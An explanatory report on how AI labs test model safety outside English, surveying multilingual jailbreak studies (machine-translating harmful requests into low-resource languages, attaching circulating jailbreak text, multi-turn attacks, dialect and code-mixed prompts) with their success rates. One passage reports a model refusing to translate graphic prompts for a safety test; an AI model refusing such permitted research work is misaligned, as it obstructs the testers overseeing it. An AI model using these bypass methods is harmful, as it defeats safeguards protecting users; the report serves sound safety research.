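# Language coverage in AI lab red teaming, bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure

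## How AI labs let outsiders look for flaws

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. People can misuse a model, for instance by asking for help with a weapon or a fraud. A model can also harm someone who asked in good faith, by giving dangerous advice. Labs test for both problems, and they also let outsiders look for flaws because their own staff miss some. Some outsiders do red teaming for the lab, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its flaws. Others search independently and report what they find, either for a reward (a bug bounty) or without payment.

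Safety testing relies heavily on English. Most multilingual safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Language coverage means which languages and dialects testers used, for which harms, how thoroughly, and who the testers were, so a claim that a lab has tested a model "in Hindi" describes only part of it.

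### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. At that stage, it will continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Labs then add safety training. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, describes the usual method as fine-tuning on curated examples of harmful and harmless requests, combined with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. This makes the tendency to refuse part of the model itself.

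Labs put further safeguards around the model. One is a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic has tested classifiers that focus on a few specific harms and follow a list of principles about which content to allow. Labs also monitor accounts and act against abusers.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safeguards should have stopped. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks unblock only minor bad behaviour, while others unblock a wide range of harmful output. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in a page, file or message to hijack a model that is acting for a user, who may have done nothing wrong.

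Both the model and its classifiers learn from examples, most of which are in English. The Frontier Model Forum reports that safety training rarely happens in other languages, and then only in a handful with plenty of data. For the remaining languages, a lab depends on safety training carrying over from the languages it covered. A model that has learned to refuse a request in English should refuse the same request in Swahili if it processes the two sentences in a similar way internally. Whether it does depends partly on how much Swahili was in its training data. If there was little, the model may process the request well enough to answer it but miss the pattern that triggers a refusal.

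*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers some correlational support for this account. In the languages it studied, harmful prompts connected only weakly to the internal patterns that mark harm in English, whether they were translated literally or adapted to local culture. Distance between languages also seems to matter, since *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *LSR* cites an earlier finding that human-feedback training cut harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of data but by only 20% in those with little.

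Fine-tuning a model on a new language may weaken its refusals even when every training example is harmless, according to work discussed in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). Adapting an existing model to serve speakers of African languages could therefore make it less safe.

Classifiers have the same shortage of examples. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, a classifier designed for Southeast Asia and trained on harmful prompts in nine languages. It improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over LlamaGuard, which was built mainly around English. Translating each message into English and classifying the translation takes fewer resources. One study in the review found that this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages, although translation can lose the harmful intent.

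When a safeguard fails outside English, it is often unclear which layer failed, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. English is also not always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

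### Languages, dialects and scripts

A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or group. In Arabic, for example, an Egyptian may ask "how are you?" with *izzayyak* and a Moroccan with *labas*. A script is a writing system. Hindi speakers write the greeting नमस्ते in the Devanagari script, and many also type it in Latin letters as *namaste*. A tester who tries only Devanagari learns little about how the safeguards handle the Latin spelling.

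Code-switching means mixing two or more languages or dialects in one conversation or sentence. A Kenyan office worker might write "*Nitakupigia simu* after the meeting", which starts with the Swahili for "I will phone you". Attackers mix languages to confuse safeguards, but Lemofouet and colleagues point out that people in Africa commonly talk this way. A test that treats mixed speech only as an attack therefore leaves out ordinary users.

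A low-resource language has little text available for training models, even if many people speak it. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, has over 75 million speakers and is by far the most widely spoken language in Nigeria, according to APiCS Online's *Structure dataset 17*. Yet Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, a public collection of recordings for training speech systems, has 15 hours of the language from 57 people.

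Written data is scarce too, and some of what looks like Nigerian Pidgin is a neighbouring variety. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (2024) distinguishes Nigerian Pidgin (also called Naija) from West African Pidgin English, and cites a count of 25,000 sentences online in Naija and 160,000 in West African Pidgin English. A model that learns "Pidgin" from the web may therefore learn mostly a variety that many Nigerians do not speak. A lab that tested in that variety could report in good faith that it had covered Pidgin without having tested Naija.

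### Three channels for outsiders

Outsiders can reach a lab by three routes. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, and there are exceptions to most of it.

| | Commissioned red teaming | Bug bounty | Vulnerability disclosure policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | People whom the lab selects | Anyone who accepts the rules, or selected applicants if the programme is private | Anyone |
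| Who pays | The lab, for the tester's time | The lab, for each flaw it accepts | Nobody |
| What is secret | Most of the work, under a confidentiality agreement | Varies; private programmes often require an agreement | Usually the details, until a repair is ready |
| When it operates | Mainly before release, sometimes after | Mainly after release | After release |

In commissioned red teaming, a lab asks people outside its staff, called external testers, to red-team for it. The testers a lab can call on are its roster. In 2023, OpenAI recruited a roster called the Red Teaming Network. Members worked under a non-disclosure agreement and were paid for their time, which could be as little as five hours a year. The selection criteria included fluency in more than one language. However, OpenAI chose members for each project, so a Hausa speaker could belong to the network for a year without being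 asked to test in Hausa.

The lab also decides which version of the model testers see. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe the trade-off. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but it behaves differently from the product people will use. The released product has every safeguard, but users already have access to it. This choice limits what testers working on language coverage can conclude. Someone who gets a harmful answer in Swahili from an early version, for example, cannot know whether a classifier would have blocked it later.

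Labs turn some findings into automated tests and summarise some in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests and their results. The lab largely controls what is made public about the findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the terms for third-party assessors, whom OpenAI distinguishes from red teamers. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, and their pay never depends on the result.

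Bug bounties come from software security. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) defines them as programmes that give researchers a financial incentive to find and report vulnerabilities in specific systems. Each programme has a scope, the rules stating which products and kinds of flaw it accepts. Staff then carry out triage, the first sorting of reports, to check whether each flaw is real, new, in scope and serious. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws that excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI pays for universal jailbreaks in biology through a private bounty, which requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement. Some bounties start before release. Anthropic, for example, offered rewards for breaking a system it had not yet launched.

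Commissioned testers are paid for their time, while bounty hunters are paid only if they find a flaw. A bounty hunter who spends a week testing in Yoruba and finds nothing earns nothing, and will probably consider that when choosing the next target.

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a lab's published terms for receiving flaw reports, with or without payment. In it, the lab mainly explains where to send reports and promises not to sue people for honest research. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with US, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, advises software suppliers to accept reports from anyone regardless of nationality or age and to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements. Vulnerability disclosure is the only one of the three routes that does not require the lab to have anticipated the flaw or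 the language.

Such policies were developed for faulty code, but a model that gives a harmful answer in Tamil may contain none. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour from one of its security policies and directs people who report them to separate channels. Anthropic has invited anyone to email a safety concern with enough detail for staff to replicate it. Anthropic (2025) listed a disclosure policy, private bounties and that email address as separate mechanisms, but the company has since moved its vulnerability disclosure into its bug bounty programme.

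### Two kinds of language flaw

If a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers the same request in Zulu, this can be called a transfer flaw, because the safety it learned in English has not carried over. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) cites four earlier studies of this pattern. A lab can search for transfer flaws without knowing much about the places where people speak the language. It can have English prompts that the model should refuse translated, then compare the harmful-response rate (the share of harmful test prompts that receive a harmful answer) between the two languages.

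That procedure cannot find local harms, which have no English original. For example, a word that a dictionary translates as an ordinary noun may be an ethnic slur in one region, and an English-speaking reviewer who reads the translation will see nothing wrong. Lemofouet and colleagues mention a case from Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria and Niger, in which a model recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Spotting that error takes knowledge of the products as well as the language.

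The Frontier Model Forum makes much the same distinction between "multilingual" and "multicultural" weaknesses, and adds that local conditions can change how dangerous an answer is. In a country with weak controls on biological materials, information that is low-risk elsewhere may meaningfully help an attacker.

Transfer flaws and local harms overlap, as when someone uses a local idiom to make a forbidden request, but they call for different testers. A competent translator can do much of the testing for transfer flaws. Local harms need a tester who knows the place, and the lab may not know beforehand what to ask that person to look for.

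### The path from discovery to repair

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates flaw reports, divides the handling of a software flaw into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The handling of a language flaw follows roughly the same phases but can stall at more points.

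A harmful answer in Nigerian Pidgin will be found only if a lab chooses to test Pidgin and finds a speaker, or if a speaker comes across the answer by chance. That speaker, or whoever grades the answers, must also recognise it as harmful. A tester who knows only English may understand some of the words but miss an insult.

Someone who finds a flaw must be allowed to report it, and a bounty's scope may exclude it. The staff who receive the report must also be able to understand it. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* for US agencies asks for reports in English "if possible", and Anthropic lists English as its preferred language for security reports, so the finder may have to use English to explain an insult that works only in Pidgin.

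The last step is to fix the flaw. A lab might retrain the model, adjust a classifier or block a phrase, and then someone has to check in Pidgin that the change worked. CERT/CC makes the reporter responsible for confirming a fix, and in this case the reporter may be the only person involved who can read the model's answer.

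## What safety tests find outside English

In 2023, researchers could get past GPT-4's safeguards about half the time by translating a harmful request into Zulu with Google Translate. By 2026, this method mostly failed on the commercial models researchers tested. Safeguards still fail much more often when testers hold a longer conversation, give a request a local setting or ask for a different kind of task. How much a lab gains from adding a language therefore depends heavily on how it tests in that language.

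### The first measurements

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public English test set, into 12 languages. They sent each one to GPT-4 with no jailbreak text added, translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand. They counted an answer as harmful if the model engaged with the request, and as unclear if the answer was nonsense or missed the point. The table gives the results for English and seven of the other languages.

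| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). This is a fair estimate of the success rate for an attacker who can keep switching languages, but it overstates the risk in any one of them.

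A low harmful-response rate in a language can mean that a model is safe in that language or that it barely works in it. In Hmong, GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, but its harmful-response rate was only 29% because two-thirds of its answers were unclear. Some of these only identified the language or translated the request into English. Excluding unclear answers, about 86% of the Hmong answers were harmful, compared with 76% of the Zulu answers.

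Yong and colleagues shared their findings with OpenAI before publishing. Their paper reports no reply. They described the weakness in full because it was so simple that they expected bad actors to find it anyway.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set that later studies have reused. It has 315 harmful English prompts, which native speakers translated into nine languages. The researchers classed Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource because each made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

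The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two situations. In one, they sent the prompts unchanged, as an ordinary user might. Both models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the English prompts. In the three low-resource languages, the average was 14.9% for GPT-3.5 and 10.2% for GPT-4. The gaps also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 did unusually badly on weapons in Bengali and on drugs in Thai.

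In the other situation, they attached an English jailbreak text circulating online. GPT-3.5's harmful-response rate rose to 72.1% in English and averaged 80.9% in the other nine languages. For GPT-4 the figures were 28.3% and 40.7%. The amount of data available for a language now made little difference, so the jailbreak text was probably the main cause of the harmful responses.

Both studies used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their results can be roughly checked against each other. The harmful-response rates for plain prompts were 13.3% and 12.7% in Bengali. They were further apart in Thai, at 10.4% and 5.1%.

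### Plain translation in 2026

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2 Flash, Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. They machine-translated MultiJail's prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. To filter out bad translations, they translated each prompt back into English and scored its similarity to the original on three measures. They kept only the 47 prompts that scored more than one standard deviation above the average for their language on all three.

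Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of these single messages in any language, with rates of 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model did best in English, but the differences in harmful answers between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With 47 prompts, one more harmful answer moves a model's rate by about two percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest gap.

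Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with a harmful-response rate of 83% for Swahili in Deng and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, and conclude that safeguards have improved. The two results are not comparable, because the 83% comes from prompts with the English jailbreak text attached. For plain Swahili prompts, GPT-3.5's rate was 7.9%, lower than DeepSeek-V3's 13.0%. The methods also differed, since Deng and colleagues used human translators and the full set of 315 prompts.

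The Zulu results are better evidence of progress. Yong and colleagues and Marx and Dunaiski both sent single, machine-translated requests, and the rate fell from 53% on GPT-4 to under 10% on six of the seven newer models. The two studies used different test sets, and the translation filter removed most of the later study's requests. But the two sets gave nearly the same rate for Bengali on the same version of GPT-4, so easier requests probably do not explain such a large drop.

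Zhang and colleagues ran all of MultiJail on 16 models from five companies. They tested most models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each configuration. The table shows the range of harmful-response rates in each model family, averaged over ten languages including English.

| Model family | Lowest configuration | Highest configuration |
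|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemini | 3.5% | 11.8% |
| Grok | 5.3% | 28.1% |

GPT-4's average over the same ten languages in 2023 works out at about 5.5%, in the middle of the newer GPT range. The comparison is rough because the graders differed and the study's newer GPT models are small models such as GPT-4.1 mini. Still, it gives no sign that OpenAI's small models were much safer on this test than GPT-4 was three years earlier.

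Grok accounts for 16 of the 22 configurations that were most vulnerable in English. Across all its configurations, Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were often most vulnerable in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier studies would suggest. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the work with another test set, 22 of 53 configurations were again most vulnerable in English, but this time eight of them were GPT models. They have no firm explanation. A lab therefore cannot work out a model's weakest language from the amount of training data alone.

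Averages also hide failures on particular requests. Zhang and colleagues separated these out with a statistical model from educational testing, where it serves to tell a weak student from a hard question. It estimates the chance of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the AI model's general safety and δ adjusts it for the language. The opposing terms are β, the prompt's difficulty in English; γ, the difficulty the language adds overall; and τ, any remaining difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability.

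A high τ means that models handle a request worse in, say, Javanese than their general record in Javanese would predict. By this measure, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest values were more common for concrete subjects such as theft and weapons than for discrimination. So a lab could report a good average in Javanese even if its model had serious gaps on particular subjects.

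In low-resource languages, models also more often gave a safe answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. A tester who tries each prompt only once will miss some of the harmful answers.

Small differences can remain even in languages with plenty of data. Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz (2026) compared English and Portuguese in *A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs*. They judged current guardrails sufficient but saw room for improvement, particularly in Portuguese.

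### Longer conversations and local settings

Marx and Dunaiski's other experiment used whole conversations, in which an attacker spreads a harmful aim over several messages that each look harmless. They started with a public set of 537 English conversations in which human red-teamers had jailbroken a model, and kept the 55 that passed the same translation filter.

The researchers first sent the messages to all seven models as a fixed script, regardless of the models' answers. Native speakers then corrected the opening message of each conversation and carried on in their own way for up to ten messages. Each language had three testers, except Swahili, which had one. The testers used three of the models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok) and decided for themselves whether a conversation had turned harmful.

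| Language | Script, seven models | Human testers, three models | Range between testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 79.5–93.8% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 86.7–91.0% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | one tester |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 29.2–78.8% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 36.7–74.1% |

Marx and Dunaiski report that the average harmful-response rate rose from 59.8% with the script to 75.8% with human testers. The two averages cover different sets of models, so the effect of using people is hard to determine. The unweighted average of the five human-tester figures is 72.1%, so the 75.8% must give some languages more weight than others.

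They attribute the low scripted rates in Xhosa and Zulu to poor machine translation. Some evidence supports this. Models gave more irrelevant and garbled answers in those two languages, and the rates rose once people had corrected the wording. But human testers also raised the rate by 15 points in English, where nothing needed translating, and by only 12 to 13 points in Xhosa and Zulu, so much of the improvement probably came from people reacting to what the model wrote. The tester's skill also seems to matter a great deal. The least successful Zulu tester got harmful results in 29% of conversations and the most successful in 79%. If a lab hires one Zulu speaker and finds little, the reason may be the tester rather than the model.

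The script succeeded more than half the time in English on all seven models, from 52.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% on GPT-4o mini, though these rates may be inflated because every conversation in the set had already worked in English on some model. This is a general weakness in long conversations, and a lab could find it by testing only in English. A lab that tests only single messages would miss it, even if it added ten languages.

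Changing the setting of a request can also expose failures that a translated list of requests misses. The *LSR* benchmark includes harmful requests with a cultural pretext, which models refused at high rates in English. In the West African languages, safeguards failed 35–55% of the time, possibly because what models learned in English about refusing such requests did not carry over. The benchmark covers Igala, a Nigerian language that had no safety tests of its own and hardly appears in established language datasets.

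### Dialects, creoles and mixed speech

The most detailed results here come from Singapore. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, tested six models in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, a local variety of English with creole-like features. They started with hateful statements that reflect Singapore's social groups and slurs, and gave the models three tasks: replying to a hateful remark, choosing which group (if any) should fill a blank in a hateful sentence, and rewriting a hateful statement as an engaging social media post. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini.

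| Language | Hateful reply in conversation | Named a group in the blank | Wrote a hateful post |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Singlish | 0.1% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 40.5% | 15.0% |
| Malay | 0.0% | 8.3% | 15.6% |
| Tamil | 0.4% | 72.8% | 45.0% |

A lab that tested only conversation would have concluded that this model was safe in all five. The writing task showed a gap of more than 30 points between English and Singlish. Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English, so GPT-4o mini presumably understands it fairly well, and poor comprehension is not an obvious explanation for the gap.

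The other five models were small open ones, and most also wrote hateful posts far more often in Singlish than in English. One of them, SeaLLM, had extra training for Southeast Asian languages, yet it wrote hateful posts 59.6% of the time in Singlish and 9.4% in English. These rates depend on the set-up. When the researchers put two sample posts before the request, GPT-4o mini's rate dropped to 0.4% in Singlish but doubled to 31.1% in Malay. GPT-4o mini also graded the replies and posts, including its own, although its grades agreed well with those of human graders on a sample.

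Translating a prompt into a regional variety does not always bypass a model's safeguards. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) found that plain translation into Cantonese or Shanghainese succeeded only 0–4% of the time on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner, using 50 prompts.

Researchers have begun to test image generators in dialects too. *Not Safe for All* (2026) covers Jamaican English, Chicano English and Bavarian, among others. It used a language model to translate the prompts into dialect, but the model refused to translate many of the most graphic ones, so the final test set has few examples of some of the worst content. Any lab that uses a safety-trained model to prepare its tests could have the same problem.

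Most of the evidence on how chatbots handle mixed languages comes from deliberate attacks. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a review of research on mixed-language models, describes work in which models often complied with mixed-language requests that they would have refused in English. The models complied more often as researchers mixed in more languages, especially low-resource ones. Few people mix that many languages in everyday speech, so these results may exaggerate the risk to ordinary users.

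*Going PLACES* (2026) comes closer to real use. It collected mixed-language prompts for image generators from people in the Global South, translated the non-English parts into English, and ran both versions through automated safety filters. For 2.13% of prompts, a filter flagged the English version but passed the mixed one. The total includes harmless prompts, so the share of harmful prompts that passed because of the mixing could be considerably higher.

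Models may also fail to recognise abuse in text that mixes languages. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested them on English mixed with Indian languages such as Hindi, Tamil and Bengali, all in Latin letters. Most models scored below 50% at detecting harmful content. A safety classifier with the same weakness would miss a lot of ordinary abuse.

Safeguards can also block harmless messages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a "dialect penalty", in which an automated system treats harmless features of a dialect as signs of harm. A lab could lower its harmful-response rate in a dialect by blocking much of what its speakers write, so it needs to test harmless messages too. The paper also notes that test sets rarely include mixed speech or languages typed in another script, so error rates for these are largely unknown.

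### A closing gap or a hidden one

The gap seems to have narrowed for some languages on plain, single requests, most clearly for Zulu. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether Grok looked safer outside English only because it failed to understand the prompts. They found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of the answers they audited, and correcting for it changed Grok's rates by less than one percentage point. Confusion therefore does not explain the low rates, at least for that family of models and for languages as large as Swahili and Bengali.

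In smaller languages it may account for much more. Hmong was an early example, and Deng and colleagues found others. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to only 1.3% of their Bengali prompts, but 41% of its Bengali answers were invalid. When Deng's team translated the jailbreak text from English into each target language, GPT-3.5's average harmful-response rate fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suspect the model no longer understood the text well enough to follow it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reported that poor comprehension of Yoruba made attacks appear less successful without making the models safe.

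Mistranslation can hide a gap by turning a harmful request into nonsense, but it can also create one. Native speakers checked MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts for Zhang and colleagues and found noticeable problems in 11%, even though human translators had produced the set. One Bengali prompt used the word for medicine instead of the word for illegal drugs. Severe errors like this were more common among the prompts with the largest apparent gaps, perhaps because models answered the milder question and the grader counted the answer as harmful. But across the whole set, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the size of the gap from prompt to prompt.

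A model that understands a language better will not necessarily refuse harmful requests in it more reliably. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models can internally distinguish harmful from harmless requests in lower-resource languages and still fail to refuse the harmful ones. If so, a model that improves at Xhosa could become more dangerous in Xhosa for a while, because it would give usable answers to harmful requests instead of nonsense. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* argues on related grounds that translated test sets and refusal rates are not enough to judge safety.

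The narrowing is therefore most credible for plain requests in widely spoken languages. A lab that runs another translated list in one of these languages will probably find few new flaws. It is likely to learn more from skilled native speakers who hold full conversations, try several kinds of task and use everyday mixed or local speech. The case for this is strongest in languages such as Xhosa, Yoruba and Igala, where a low harmful-response rate is weak evidence of safety.

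These figures don't apply directly to the flagship models of late 2026. Even the newest models in Zhang and colleagues' study, such as Gemini 3 Flash (in preview), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, belong to earlier generations or to cheaper product lines. Newer models may refuse more reliably. They probably also understand more languages, so a lab that once recorded a low rate in Xhosa because its model wrote nonsense would need to test again.

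## Which languages labs say they test

A lab can publish four numbers about a model's languages: how many the product supports, how many its testers speak, how many the lab tested it in, and how many the lab has published results for. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o's outside testers spoke 45 languages. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had tested Claude Fable 5.1's answers to harmful requests in seven languages. Anthropic's smaller figure is better evidence of testing because it counts languages used in tests, and Anthropic names them.

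### The four counts

A lab's supported languages are those in which it offers the product or expects the model to work. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with pages in languages including Hindi and Thai. The Hindi version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the world's most intelligent and best-aligned. The page is good evidence that OpenAI wants Hindi-speaking customers, but it doesn't show whether anyone tested the model's refusals in Hindi.

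Some labs do not list the languages they support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, says only that Claude is multilingual, usually replies in the user's language, and gives answers whose quality varies by language.

A lab whose testers speak many languages could have tested in many languages, but it may not have. Someone who speaks Wolof, French and English may do all of their testing in English, particularly if the lab sets the task in English.

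Test languages are those in which a person or program prompted the model. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, using a multilingual version of a standard exam for language models, but its main test of harmful requests used seven languages.

A lab can also use a knowledge exam in place of a safety test. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers a kind of safety classifier, models that sort content according to a policy the user supplies. For its multilingual evaluation, OpenAI used a knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages. OpenAI notes that the exam does not directly assess how well the models classify content, which a reader who saw only "evaluated in 14 languages" could easily miss.

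The last count is the number of languages with published results. If a lab tests in ten languages but publishes only one average, outsiders cannot tell which language had the weakest results.

The numbers often shrink from the first count to the last, but they do not have to. A lab can test in more languages than its testers know by machine-translating prompts.

### GPT-4o's 45 languages

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is now mainly of historical interest, but it gives unusually full figures about external testers. More than 100 testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, tested the model in four phases from early March to late June 2024. GPT-4o could take in and produce speech as well as text, and much of the testing concerned its voice.

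| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Kind of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development | Single messages |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Single messages and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates | Longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app | Longer conversations in real time |

The phases add up to 170 places, so either some people took part more than once or the total was well above 100, and OpenAI does not say which.

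OpenAI does not name the 45 languages, so readers cannot tell whether they include Nigerian Pidgin or are mostly European. It also does not say how many testers spoke each one. That number matters because one tester can find far fewer flaws than another in the same language and the same models, as the Zulu results in the previous section showed.

The testers may not have spoken all 45 languages between them in every phase. The ten people in the first phase could have done so only if each spoke four or five languages that nobody else in the group spoke. Early versions of the model were therefore probably tested in fewer languages than later ones. If a language's only speaker joined in the last phase, a flaw that appeared in that language would have been found in a final candidate, when there was less time to retrain the model.

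OpenAI doesn't report testing hours either, for the whole project or for any language. A tester who tried three Swahili prompts would add as much to the count as one who spent a month on Swahili.

It is also unclear which harms were tested in which languages. OpenAI lists 13 subjects that testers covered, including disallowed content, bias, fraud and private information. The last is "multilingual observations", which makes language look like a separate topic. A thorough test would examine each harm in each language, and covering the other 12 subjects in all 45 languages would have meant testing 540 combinations. OpenAI does not report how many testers tried. A Yoruba speaker, for example, may have tested the model's answers about self-harm, or may only have noticed that its accent was odd. Testers did report that GPT-4o sometimes spoke other languages with a non-native accent.

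### What OpenAI published outside English

One of GPT-4o's safety results separates English from other languages. In rare cases, the model began to imitate the user's voice, which could help someone impersonate another person. OpenAI built a classifier to stop the output if the voice was not one it had approved, and measured the classifier's precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of real problems it caught).

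| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Non-English | 0.95 | 1.0 |

In a note to the web version of the card, OpenAI says the non-English sample covers roughly the 20 most-spoken languages and that performance will not be the same in all of them. Testers spoke 45 languages, but OpenAI published only one row of results for the non-English sample. That row concerns the sound of a voice, so it is little evidence of whether GPT-4o would refuse a harmful request in any of these languages.

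Multilingual testing did have some effect. OpenAI reused testers' data, which included examples in several languages, and found that the classifier performed differently across languages. The company also acknowledges that its moderation may refuse too often when people speak a language other than English.

OpenAI checked whether GPT-4o treated speakers differently depending on their accent, and found no variation in its safety behaviour. The test used 27 voice samples from people in a wide range of countries. OpenAI says it was limited to English and that future tests should include other languages.

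The only results for individual languages other than English measure ability. OpenAI worked with outside researchers and language specialists to test GPT-4o in five African languages. The table shows the share of translated school science questions that GPT-4o and its predecessor answered correctly.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Swahili | 83.5% | 86.5% |
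| Hausa | 28.8% | 75.4% |
| Amharic | 27.4% | 71.4% |
| Northern Sotho | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Yoruba | 31.7% | 65.8% |

GPT-4o improved by 34 to 47 percentage points in four of the five African languages. This is a strong reason to retest safety in them, since a model that understands Hausa better can also give more useful answers to dangerous questions in Hausa. OpenAI evidently had access to people who knew these languages well, but it published no refusal or harmful-response rates for any of them.

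The text and tables reporting such results can disagree, so anyone quoting them should check both. OpenAI says in its commentary that accuracy in Hausa rose from 6.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.4% with GPT-4o. According to the table, those are the figures for Amharic, and Hausa rose from 26.1% to 75.4%.

The web page and PDF versions of the card are both dated August 8, 2024, but their results differ. On safety tests that OpenAI converted from text to speech, the score for avoiding unsafe spoken answers is 1.0 on the web page and 0.93 in the PDF. The PDF's table of voice results also lacks the note about 20 languages. An auditor should therefore record which version a figure came from and keep a copy of that version.

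### Claude Fable 5.1's seven languages

Unlike OpenAI's card, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 names the test languages, which are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy, such as illegal substances and targeted violence. It also sent harmless requests on the same subjects in the same languages, so a model could not do well by refusing everything.

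Anthropic publishes the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response. The harmful-response rates below are 100% minus that share. The first column is for the model as developers get it through Anthropic's programming interface (API), with no added instructions. The second is for Claude.ai, the consumer product, where the model receives Anthropic's standing instructions on how to behave.

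| Model | API, no instructions | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
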